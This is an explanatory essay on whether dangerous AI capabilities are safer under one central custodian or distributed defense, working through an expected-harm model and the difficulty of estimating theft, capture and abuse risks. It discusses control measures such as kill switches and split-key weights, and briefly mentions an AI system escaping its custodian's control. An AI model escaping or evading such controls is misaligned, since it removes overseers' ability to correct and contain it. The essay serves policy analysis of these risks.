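# Choosing between central AI control and distributed defense when the risk of central failure cannot be estimated

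## Central control, distributed defense and expected harm

Central control and distributed defense are two ways to allocate AI capabilities that could do mass harm, such as the ability to design a new pathogen or break into thousands of computer systems at once. Under central control, a single authority, called the custodian, holds the most dangerous capabilities and decides who may use them. Under distributed defense, many parties hold them, and society relies on many independent actors to patch software, watch for outbreaks and monitor networks. A mixed design combines several separately governed custodians with these independent defenders.

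Both central control and distributed defense have backers in current policy debates. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats that recommendation as a sign of where policy may go, and studies the extreme case in which the US government merges all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns against moving toward centralization. It argues that alarm over Mythos, a model built by Anthropic, is pushing American policy toward export controls and gated releases, and that trying to keep advanced models from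 bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing the systems those actors would attack.

Neither arrangement is safe by default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated access can give a few organizations outsized authority, while spreading access leaves it unclear whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities. The result, it argues, depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. That seems right, but choosing between the arrangements requires a common scale for comparing the ways each can fail. The usual scale is expected harm.

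### Proposals for each arrangement

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a very pure form of central control, in which one international body would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a more detailed plan modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside it. The US would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone, but releasing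 a model or changing what it is trained to value would require a two-thirds majority plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The plan's physical safeguards are meant partly to constrain its largest member, the US. Half the datacenters would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine founders to agree. Control would still be central, because there would be one project and one body deciding who may use what it builds.

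Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a concrete proposal for distributed defense in *d/acc* (2025). The abbreviation stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers without giving central authorities more power. Buterin illustrates how such a defense could work without relying on any single office by imagining a pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and open-source instructions allow any modern medical facility to make a vaccine within weeks. Air filters already in place cut transmission before most people do anything. Once about 60 percent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, each case produces fewer than one new case on average and the outbreak dies out.

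Buterin argues against central control because the center is often itself a source of risk, and one of his examples is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid is airborne. He also criticizes dispersing capabilities without building defenses. Where attack is easier than defense, he argues, the result is either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently, which is a worse route to central control. The objection he found most compelling was that if AGI is three years away, nobody can build all those defenses first. His answer, if liability rules prove too weak, includes requiring industrial AI chips to have new signatures each week from three major international bodies in order to run. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all devices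 or none, so the bodies could not shut down some users and spare others. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* describes a later essay in which he opposes a strategy for safety-minded laboratories to seek a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He proposes wider defensive capacity, split model weights and broader access to open-weight models.

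Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposes something close to a mixed design. A network of laboratories in several democracies would build AI to defend against "rogue" systems. The laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of any government, though governments would pay for most of the work and a multilateral umbrella organization would set safety standards. They would share their methods with one another but not with the public. If one laboratory lost control of a system, or one country became authoritarian, the others would have AI of comparable strength. The defenses would spread more widely, through the security agencies of member countries and in part to all countries.

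Bengio presents the network as a way to avoid a single point of failure. It plausibly protects against a political collapse in one country, but it protects less against theft, because laboratories that share their progress also share their secrets. A thief who breaks into the least secure one may get most of what all of them know.

### Theft, capture and abuse

A custodian can fail in very different ways, but in each the capability ends up serving someone it should not. *Compromise* covers three of them.

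Theft means that outsiders obtain the central capability, most simply by copying the weights. The custodian may remain honest and fully in charge of its own copy, but it no longer has exclusive access. An employee smuggling the weights to a foreign intelligence service also counts as theft, because outsiders end up with them.

Capture means that a faction gains control of the authority itself. The faction could be a group of officers or executives, or one member state of a consortium, and it doesn't need to take anything out of the building. Forethought's Intelsat plan includes kill switches for one such case, in which the US takes full control of the datacenters after the project has created AGI.

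Abuse means that the people lawfully in charge use the capability against those it was supposed to protect. It involves no break-in or coup, and the technology does what its operators ask. For example, a government with an undisputed mandate might use the custodian's models to surveil and silence its opponents.

Protection against one of these can do nothing for another, or can make it worse. Encryption hinders thieves but doesn't stop a lawful director who holds the key. Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning where the weights are, but it also keeps journalists and courts from learning how officials use them. Forethought acknowledges a similar tradeoff when comparing its design with a purely American project. Bringing in more countries constrains any one of them, which protects against capture and abuse, but more actors could make information security harder and so add some exposure to theft.

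### One Western project or several

The most direct published comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which examines what would change if the West merged its AGI efforts into one. This question is narrower than the choice between central control and distributed defense, because the alternative to a merger, several large companies under regulation, is still far from distributed. But both questions depend on the same considerations.

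A merger would remove competition between Western developers, which can tempt them to neglect safety. Forethought expects the gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other, regulation could restrain several projects, and rivals also have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety work. A merger could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more room to pause at a dangerous moment. But bureaucracy might cancel out the gain from pooling, and China might centralize in response or try to slow the US down by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had promoted as the way to beat China would also be politically hard to pause, even at a dangerous moment.

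One project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the US government's best protection. But a very large project would have more staff and buildings to secure, and a single target would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The government could also impose high security standards on several companies at once. Forethought concludes that one project's weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and it does not claim to know which effect is larger. It infers that if theft is harder, fewer actors can manage it, so a merger would probably help prevent proliferation to ordinary criminals and small states. It would help less against China, which has the most resources and, because of the race, the strongest motive.

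Merging AI projects into one would clearly increase the concentration of power, though it is uncertain by how much. A merger removes rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, weakens the commercial pressure to sell advanced services widely, and ties the project more closely to the US government. These changes make it easier for a small group to seize control. Competing projects constrain each other even if nobody intends it. A well-designed central project could license its models to many companies and submit to outside checks, but these safeguards would depend on policies that a project with enormous power could reverse.

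Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether centralization is good or bad overall, but its best guess is that centralization is net bad because it concentrates power. Several effects could point either way, and even if their directions were known, one would still have to weigh a lower chance of proliferation against a higher chance of dictatorship. Forethought says it has not modeled that trade-off. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do. A reader who puts that chance higher, and who thinks a single project would reduce it, could accept the rest of the argument and still favor centralization.

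Forethought describes its 2024 analysis as a rough research note, and the evidence in it is reasoning about incentives, not measured rates. Forethought's later Intelsat plan tentatively favors an international monopoly. This does not strictly contradict the 2024 analysis, which concerns an American project rather than a coalition with split keys. Forethought also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the difference between one project and several. Still, the tension between the two notes is a reason not to treat either as a settled finding about centralization in general.

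In the security argument, Forethought compares one project with several at the same date. A merged project would have more resources, so at any given date its AI would probably be more capable and therefore more worth stealing. A published objection is that the arrangements should be compared at equal capability, because the dangers depend on what the AI can do and hardly at all on the date. At equal capability, the AI is equally worth stealing and the merged project guards it better, so theft is less likely. The merged project may reach the dangerous level sooner, which is a real drawback but should be counted separately.

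The reply was that a rival would have a stronger motive to steal from a merged project even at equal capability. A government that pools a nation's resources to build AGI signals that it considers AGI decisive and intends to dominate, and a rival who believes this will spend more on theft. This is plausible, but it assumes that the merger is meant to beat China. A merger for the sake of safety would send a different signal, which the reply acknowledged while describing such a merger as much less likely. Whatever the merger signals, the objection seems methodologically correct, because a chance of compromise means little without specifying what could be stolen.

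### Expected harm and the break-even probability

Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If an arrangement has a one-in-ten chance of causing 50 units of harm and otherwise causes none, its expected harm is 5 units. The measure is appealing because it puts rare disasters and frequent nuisances on the same scale.

An invented example shows how the measure applies. The two unknown facts are whether a custodian would stay sound or be compromised, and whether dispersed defenses would hold or fail. Each combination of these possibilities is a state, which gives four states. Losses run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst outcome in the example. All the numbers are illustrative.

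| State | Central control | Distributed defense | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Custodian sound, defenses hold | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Custodian compromised, defenses hold | 100 | 20 | 55 |
| 3. Custodian sound, defenses fail | 10 | 70 | 45 |
| 4. Custodian compromised, defenses fail | 100 | 70 | 75 |

Central control has the lowest loss, 10, when all goes well, because few people can misuse what only the custodian holds. If the custodian is compromised, the loss is 100 whether or not distributed defenses would have held. This assumes that a society which relied on the custodian never built enough of those defenses to matter. The Stimson Center's concern about neglected cyber resilience amounts to a concern that this assumption is coming true. Distributed defense has a loss of 20 even when the defenses hold, since attackers with capable tools will sometimes get through, and 70 when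 they fail. Because it has no custodian, its loss is the same in states 1 and 2, which differ only in whether a custodian would have been compromised. In the mixed design, compromise means losing one of several custodians.

Let *p* be the chance that the custodian is compromised and *q* the chance that dispersed defenses fail, both at the same level of AI capability. Central control loses 10 with probability 1 − *p* and 100 with probability *p*:

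10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 10 + 90*p*

Distributed defense loses 20 with probability 1 − *q* and 70 with probability *q*:

20(1 − *q*) + 70*q* = 20 + 50*q*

The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which the two are equal. Setting 10 + 90*p* = 20 + 50*q* gives 90*p* = 10 + 50*q*, and so

*p* = (1 + 5*q*)/9

Below that value central control has the lower expected harm, and above it distributed defense does.

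If *q* = 0.1, the break-even probability is 1.5/9, or about 0.17, and both arrangements have an expected harm of 25 at that point. If the true chance of compromise were 0.05, central control would have an expected harm of 14.5, well below the 25 for distributed defense. At 0.3, its expected harm would be 37, which is 12 points higher than for distributed defense. The choice therefore depends on whether the custodian's risk is above or below one in six, and there may not be enough evidence to tell.

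Weaker defenses strengthen the case for a custodian. In the formula, the break-even probability of compromise rises from 0.11 with perfect defenses (*q* = 0) to 0.39 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.67 when the defenses are certain to fail (*q* = 1). Central control therefore has the lower expected harm at any *q* if the custodian's chance of compromise is below 0.11, and the higher expected harm if it is above 0.67. The choice depends on *q* only between those values, which is where the real disputes lie.

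The mixed design's expected harm is 20 + 35*p* + 25*q* − 5*r*, where *r* is the probability that both failures happen together. Suppose the failures are independent, so that *r* = *pq*. Then at *q* = 0.1 the mixed design never has the lowest expected harm, whatever the value of *p*. It has the lowest only when *q* exceeds about 0.52 and *p* falls within a middle range. At *q* = 0.6, for instance, that range is roughly 0.43 to 0.47.

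### What the example leaves out

The two failures are probably not independent. A single AI system skilled at finding software flaws could break into the custodian's vault and defeat everyone else's patches in the same month. Correlation doesn't change the expected harm of central control or distributed defense, because each one's losses depend on only one of the two failures, so *r* appears in neither formula. It does change the expected harm of the mixed design, but only slightly with these numbers. When *p* and *q* are both 0.1, the mixed design's expected harm is 25.95 if the failures are independent and 25.5 if they always happen together. It is lower in the second case because a double failure brings a loss of 75, whereas adding the two separate increases to the starting loss of 20 would give 80. With different losses in the table, correlation could raise the expected harm instead.

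A larger simplification is that *p* and *q* are held fixed across arrangements. If a merger provokes heavier attacks, as Forethought expects, choosing central control raises *p*, and the formula should use the value that holds after the choice. The same applies to *q*, which spending on defense should lower. The mixed design is harder to handle because the table gives it the same *p* as central control, although the chance that at least one of several custodians is compromised may well exceed the chance that a single well-guarded one is.

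The table leaves out two of the considerations that weigh most in the debate. An AI system could escape its custodian's control without any human thief or usurper, and racing between countries could make the danger arrive sooner. The table also doesn't account for time. A custodian with a 2 percent chance of compromise each year has about an 18 percent chance over a decade if the years are independent, which is above the break-even point for *q* = 0.1. A fair comparison would have to count *q* over the same ten years.

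Finally, *p* combines three dangers, and the table assigns a harm of 100 to each, although a stolen copy and a captured government need not be equally bad. Combining them also hides how quickly they add up. If theft, capture and abuse each had an independent 6 percent chance, an official who looked at any one of them might call the custodian reasonably safe. But the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94³, or about 0.169, just over the break-even value of 0.167. Lowering each estimate to 5 percent brings the total to about 0.14, and central control again has the lower expected harm.

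## Why the chance of theft, capture or abuse resists estimation

In the invented example, lowering three estimates from 6 percent to 5 percent reversed the choice between central control and distributed defense. Nobody can measure a custodian's risks that precisely. Worse, the evidence may not be enough to tell 5 percent from 50 percent, and more of the same evidence may not help.

### Small, imprecise and unestimable probabilities

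A very small probability can still be well founded. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives the example of an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction, which has an annual chance of about one in ten million. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters, so the figure is based on a long record of similar events.

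An imprecise probability is a range. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia is, with 90 percent confidence, between 0.001 and 7 percent, a 7,000-fold range. They warn that policymakers tend to mishandle such ranges, either by replacing them with a midpoint or by ignoring the risk because it is so poorly understood. A high upper bound is a reason to give the risk more attention.

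Here, a probability is *unestimable* when the evidence supports neither a single value nor a range narrow enough to settle the choice. How narrow the range must be depends on the decision. If dispersed defenses have a one-in-ten chance of failing, the break-even probability of compromise is about 0.17. A range of 0.02 to 0.10 would then settle the choice in favor of central control, because all of it is below 0.17, even though its upper end is five times its lower end. A range of 0.10 to 0.25 is proportionally narrower but would not settle the choice, because it includes 0.17.

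The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, such as the share of champagne bottles that burst in a cellar, which a producer can treat as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations too singular to group with others and count. No one has run an AGI custodian, so its compromise looks like Knightian uncertainty. But novelty alone doesn't rule out an estimate. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new bridge will collapse without having seen copies of it fail, because they understand steel and wind.

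In econometrics, a quantity has an *identification problem* when different values of it would produce exactly the same data. The textbook case is supply and demand. If both curves shift from month to month, economists cannot work out the slope of either one from past prices and quantities alone, however many months they record. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but solving an identification problem requires a different kind of data or an added assumption.

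Anyone can still give a value for *p* on the Bayesian view, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence arrives. Rowe and Beard say almost all scholars of existential risk accept this view. Whether such numbers should guide policy is a separate dispute. Estimation is difficult here because evidence that should bring different people's values closer together may leave them unchanged.

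### RAND's security levels

The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts about protecting model weights and produced the best-known yardstick for theft. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system at each level can "likely thwart".

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can likely thwart |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
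| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The levels are ranked, but none has a probability of theft attached. To turn a level into a probability, an analyst would need to know what "likely" means as a number, which attackers will try, and how often. The number of attempts matters because if each had a 5 percent chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success.

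RAND came closer to probabilities when it asked its experts to score how feasible various steps toward theft would be for attackers of different strength. In one case, according to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of success and the most capable state more than 80 percent. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and a step counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. The scores are therefore not chances of losing the weights. The experts also agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones, and a custodian of the world's most dangerous AI would mostly have to worry about strong attackers.

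Theft is arguably the most measurable part of *p*. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and reason about their causes. This argument is persuasive for ordinary criminals, who attack thousands of companies a year, but it applies poorly to a state that directs its best people at one target, because such attacks are rare and mostly secret.

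On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not independently verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that neither was fully at level 3. In the replies summarized in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company offered a different rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said that it used multiple layers of protection.

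Anthropic had conceded much of this in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, met that higher standard. Anthropic's report lists ten security controls and redacts its caveats on six of them without indicating which. Anthropic has good reason to keep its weak points secret, but outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence they would most need for an estimate.

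Even a verified rating would be little help in estimating *p* for a custodian that does not exist yet, because the rating applies to two companies under commercial pressure. A government-backed custodian might reach level 4 or 5, but it would probably also face more determined attackers.

What counts as theft is also unclear. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the levels to know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A rival who learned how to build the custodian's system might not need to copy its weights. An estimate that counted only stolen files would miss this route, and conversations like these would be hard to count reliably.

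### What a clean record can show

The obvious alternative to rating defenses is to look at how often thefts have happened. Suppose that observers had watched AI laboratories for a combined 20 lab-years, say five laboratories for four years each, and seen no theft of weights. If the chance of theft is *a* in each lab-year, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *a*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *a* is about 0.14. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials:

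3/20 = 0.15

With 95 percent confidence, the annual chance of theft is below roughly 0.15. This is a weak bound, because an annual chance of 0.15 compounds to about 80 percent over a decade. Observers would need about 165 lab-years without a theft to bring the ten-year upper bound below the break-even value of 0.17. Even then, the bound for theft alone would leave no room for the chance of capture or abuse.

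RAND reports that at least one model that ranked among the best of its day, and arguably a second, has leaked beyond recovery. The news stories it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases the company had already given copies to outsiders. An analyst could fairly exclude these leaks as irrelevant to models kept under guard, or include them because a consortium that shares its models with members would be doing something similar. Counting one event in 20 lab-years raises the upper bound from 0.15 to about 0.24, and counting two raises it to about 0.31, so the bound roughly doubles depending on what the analyst counts as a theft.

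No public evidence shows that a foreign state has stolen weights from a leading American laboratory. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the Financial Times report contained no such evidence about Chinese hackers and the two companies. The rule of three can set an upper limit on a risk when no cases have been observed, but it assumes that observers notice every theft. A theft of weights can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks.

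A smaller incident shows how detection can fail even at a company that monitors its systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors at data-labeling firms gained unauthorized use of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The access path stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so this was not a theft in the relevant sense, but the timing suggests that the unauthorized use was harder to detect than to stop.

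Undetected theft creates an identification problem in the econometric sense. Let *d* be the share of thefts that come to light. Public records show only the rate of detected thefts, which is the annual rate of theft multiplied by *d*. One theft every 50 lab-years, with all thefts detected, produces the same public record on average as one theft every 5 lab-years with one in ten detected, and a longer record would not distinguish the two. If *d* is one half, the upper bound from 20 lab-years with no detected theft doubles to about 0.30 a year. If *d* could be anything down to zero, there is no useful upper bound. Other kinds of data could help, such as a defector's testimony or an intelligence agency's access to a rival's files, but the public would rarely see them.

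The rule also assumes constant conditions, but conditions have changed. ynet reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. Each generation of models is also more valuable to steal. Because of these changes, lab-years from 2023 and 2026 are barely the same kind of trial.

Bayesian estimates are subject to the same limits. Suppose the record of 20 clean lab-years is accurate, and one analyst starts by treating every annual chance of theft from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After updating on the record, that analyst would put the chance of a theft within the next ten years at 10/31, or about 32 percent. A second analyst, who starts with more trust in the custodian, equivalent to having already seen 40 other clean years, would put it at 10/71, or about 14 percent. The break-even value lies between these two estimates,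 which differ only because the analysts started with different assumptions.

### Coups, spies and the choice of comparison

There is no record of AI custodians being captured, so an analyst has to extrapolate from something similar, and coups are the natural candidate. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts worldwide, of which 227 succeeded. With an average of roughly 145 countries in existence each year, that is about 5 attempts and 2.6 successes per 100 country-years. At a 2.6 percent annual risk, a country's chance of at least one successful coup in a decade is about 23 percent, which is above the break-even value.

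Few people would apply that figure to the United States, because coups have mostly struck poorer countries with weak institutions. The US has had no successful coup since its constitution took effect in 1789. By the rule of three, 237 years without one put the annual chance below about 1.3 percent, or 12 percent over a decade. Even one of the longest records without a coup is therefore compatible with a substantial risk. An international project would also include countries with different histories. South Korea, one of the nine founders in Forethought's Intelsat plan, had military coups in 1961 and 1979, and in December 2024 its president declared martial law, which parliament overturned within hours.

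Coups are rare in stable democracies because they need soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and the public to acquiesce, and enough of these people refuse. A faction that controls highly capable AI might need far fewer willing people, since the AI could do much of the planning, surveillance and administration. If so, the custodian's AI could weaken the restraint that keeps coups rare, and the historical rate would understate the risk. Coup statistics could also overstate the risk, because seizing a datacenter falls far short of governing a country, and an AI system can have a kill switch, while most governments have nothing equivalent. We cannot tell from coup statistics which of these differences matters more.

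Insider betrayal is better documented, which makes the difficulty of estimating its chance easier to see. Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people, about three a year. A few million Americans hold security clearances, so the rate is very roughly one spy per million cleared people per year. At that rate, a custodian with 5,000 staff would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one known betrayal in a decade (50,000 person-years).

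The Manhattan Project is arguably a closer match. At least five of its workers passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer at Los Alamos, and George Koval, who worked mainly at Oak Ridge. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. If it had employed that many for three years, the rate would be one spy per 78,000 person-years, and the same 5,000-person custodian would have about a 47 percent chance of betrayal in a decade. But most of those 130,000 were construction and factory workers who did not know the project was making a bomb. Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked, had only a few thousand staff. At the Los Alamos rate, betrayal at the custodian within a decade would be close to certain.

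These calculations give 5 percent, 47 percent and nearly 100 percent for the same event because each uses a different, defensible comparison. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More years of data would make the rate within each class more precise but would not settle which class a custodian belongs to. The counts are also incomplete, since cases can stay secret for decades. The FBI investigated Seborer in the 1950s, but the public learned about him only in 2019, when historians published his story.

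Known betrayals also differ from the theft of an AI model in what the spy gave away. Fuchs handed over designs, and Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and a bomb. A model's weights would be close to a working product for anyone with the computers to run them. A state might therefore recruit harder for weights than for blueprints, so historical rates of betrayal might understate the risk, although modern monitoring of staff might make them overstate it.

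Abuse is the hardest of the three to count, because those who commit it control the records and often decide what counts as abuse. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret program to disrupt domestic political groups, including civil rights organizations. The public learned of it after activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent the files to newspapers. The officials involved held their posts lawfully, and many considered the work part of their duty. An analyst estimating a base rate of abuse would have to decide whether such programs count, how severe they must be, and how many remain undiscovered. An official defending the custodian would make those decisions differently from a journalist investigating it.

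### Attackers who respond to defenses

Unlike earthquakes, thieves and plotters study the defenses they face, so *p*, the chance of theft, capture or abuse, depends on the decision it is supposed to inform.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argue that probabilistic risk assessment does not transfer in general to attackers who gather information before choosing what to do. Analysts developed the method for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors, where they estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Even perfectly calibrated experts (whose 5 percent predictions come true 5 percent of the time) can give a misleading figure for an attack, because the attacker acts on different information from theirs.

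Suppose a vault has a weak point that opens on one day in twenty, and its defenders don't know which day. They correctly estimate that an attack on a random day would have a 5 percent chance of success. But an attacker who has discovered the day will strike then and succeed almost every time, so the 5 percent estimate is far too low for that attacker.

Defenses also change how often attackers try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dispersed laboratories face two serious attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The annual chance of theft is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If a merger halves each attempt's chance of success but the bigger prize draws six attempts a year, the annual chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. With three attempts, it would fall to about 14 percent. In its comparison of one project with several, Forethought left open whether better security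 would outweigh the extra attempts. Estimating *p* requires answering that question, and data from before the merger cannot be used to answer it because nobody was attacking a merged project then.

Economists met the same obstacle in the 1970s, when Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the new rules. Attackers can likewise adjust to a custodian's defenses, including those that don't directly protect the model weights. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's August report says that the incentive to steal weights rises as the company closes easier ways of extracting a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly.

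The adjustment can also help the defender. If a custodian is so well guarded that rivals expect to fail, few may try, and *p* would then fall by more than the added security alone suggests. Game theory can in principle calculate the outcome by solving for each side's best response to the other. But the calculation requires the attacker's budget, goals, knowledge and tolerance for being caught, all of which a rival intelligence service hides. Such a model can still rule out foolish defenses, such as guarding one door and leaving another open, but it can produce a single value of *p* only if someone assumes values for these hidden inputs.

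Publishing an estimate can change the risk. Rowe and Beard note that people who overestimate the chance of a catastrophe are likely to work harder to prevent it, which makes it less likely. A government that announced a 1 percent chance of compromise might relax its oversight and cut the security budget, which would make the figure too low.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A custodian's designers might produce a detailed safety case that puts *p* very low. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), explain why a reader should seldom take such a figure at face value. Their main case was the set of arguments that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

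P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of the disaster given that the argument is sound. A safety report normally supplies only that term. Suppose it claims a risk of 1 in a million, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The possibility of error then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is mistaken. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

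The space shuttle shows that a confident risk estimate can be badly wrong. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

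The flight record before the accident could not have settled the disagreement. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th mission. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row was about 79 percent if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right and over 99.9 percent if management's was, so either group could have taken the record as confirmation. Modest doubt about management's analysis would have been more informative. Assuming a 1 in 10 chance that the analysis was wrong, and using the engineers' figure in that case, gives a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. That is still too low, but it is a hundred times management's figure.

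A custodian is in a worse position to estimate its risk than NASA was. Shuttle flights repeated a similar task under the same physical laws, and no adversary was searching for weaknesses. NASA also learned from its losses and flew again, but a custodian may not be able to recover if a sufficiently dangerous capability is compromised. The estimators could face similar pressures, though, because the officials who know most about the custodian's security would often be those whose budgets and careers depend on its being safe.

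In the running example, suppose a review puts the ten-year chance of compromise at 2 percent, but the chance would be 50 percent if the review had missed something fundamental. Under the formula, the overall chance exceeds the break-even value of 0.17 once the chance of such an error is above about 31 percent. If the chance of compromise given an error is 90 percent, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. The formula shows that using the 2 percent figure alone assumes the review is certainly right. But it replaces one unknown number with two, the chance of an error and the chance of compromise given an error, and there is no good record of how often reviews of AGI custodians are wrong. A flawed argument for safety also does not prove danger, because its conclusion may still be true. If the argument fails, the reader has to judge the risk from whatever was known without it.

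### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability can hide how much is unknown, but analysts can report that ignorance separately. Lohn recommends doing this with two measures, Belief and Plausibility, from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The observer knows of one star among six sides, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides have no star, and the other four either have one or might, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who insists on a probability could answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the hidden sides. If the observer saw those sides too, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability, and the only uncertainty left would be the randomness of the roll.

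Lohn represents an expert's judgment about an event as a triplet of numbers that sum to one: the weight of evidence for the event, the weight of evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn gets a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die.

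A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both convert to a probability of 0.25, but an expert with the first claims to know everything relevant and to have strong evidence against the event, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of experts concerned about AI put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a skeptical group put it at 0.001. Mathematically, the two groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005 and differ only in how much evidence they see against extinction and how much they think nobody knows. It is unclear whether they do, because the study did not measure this.

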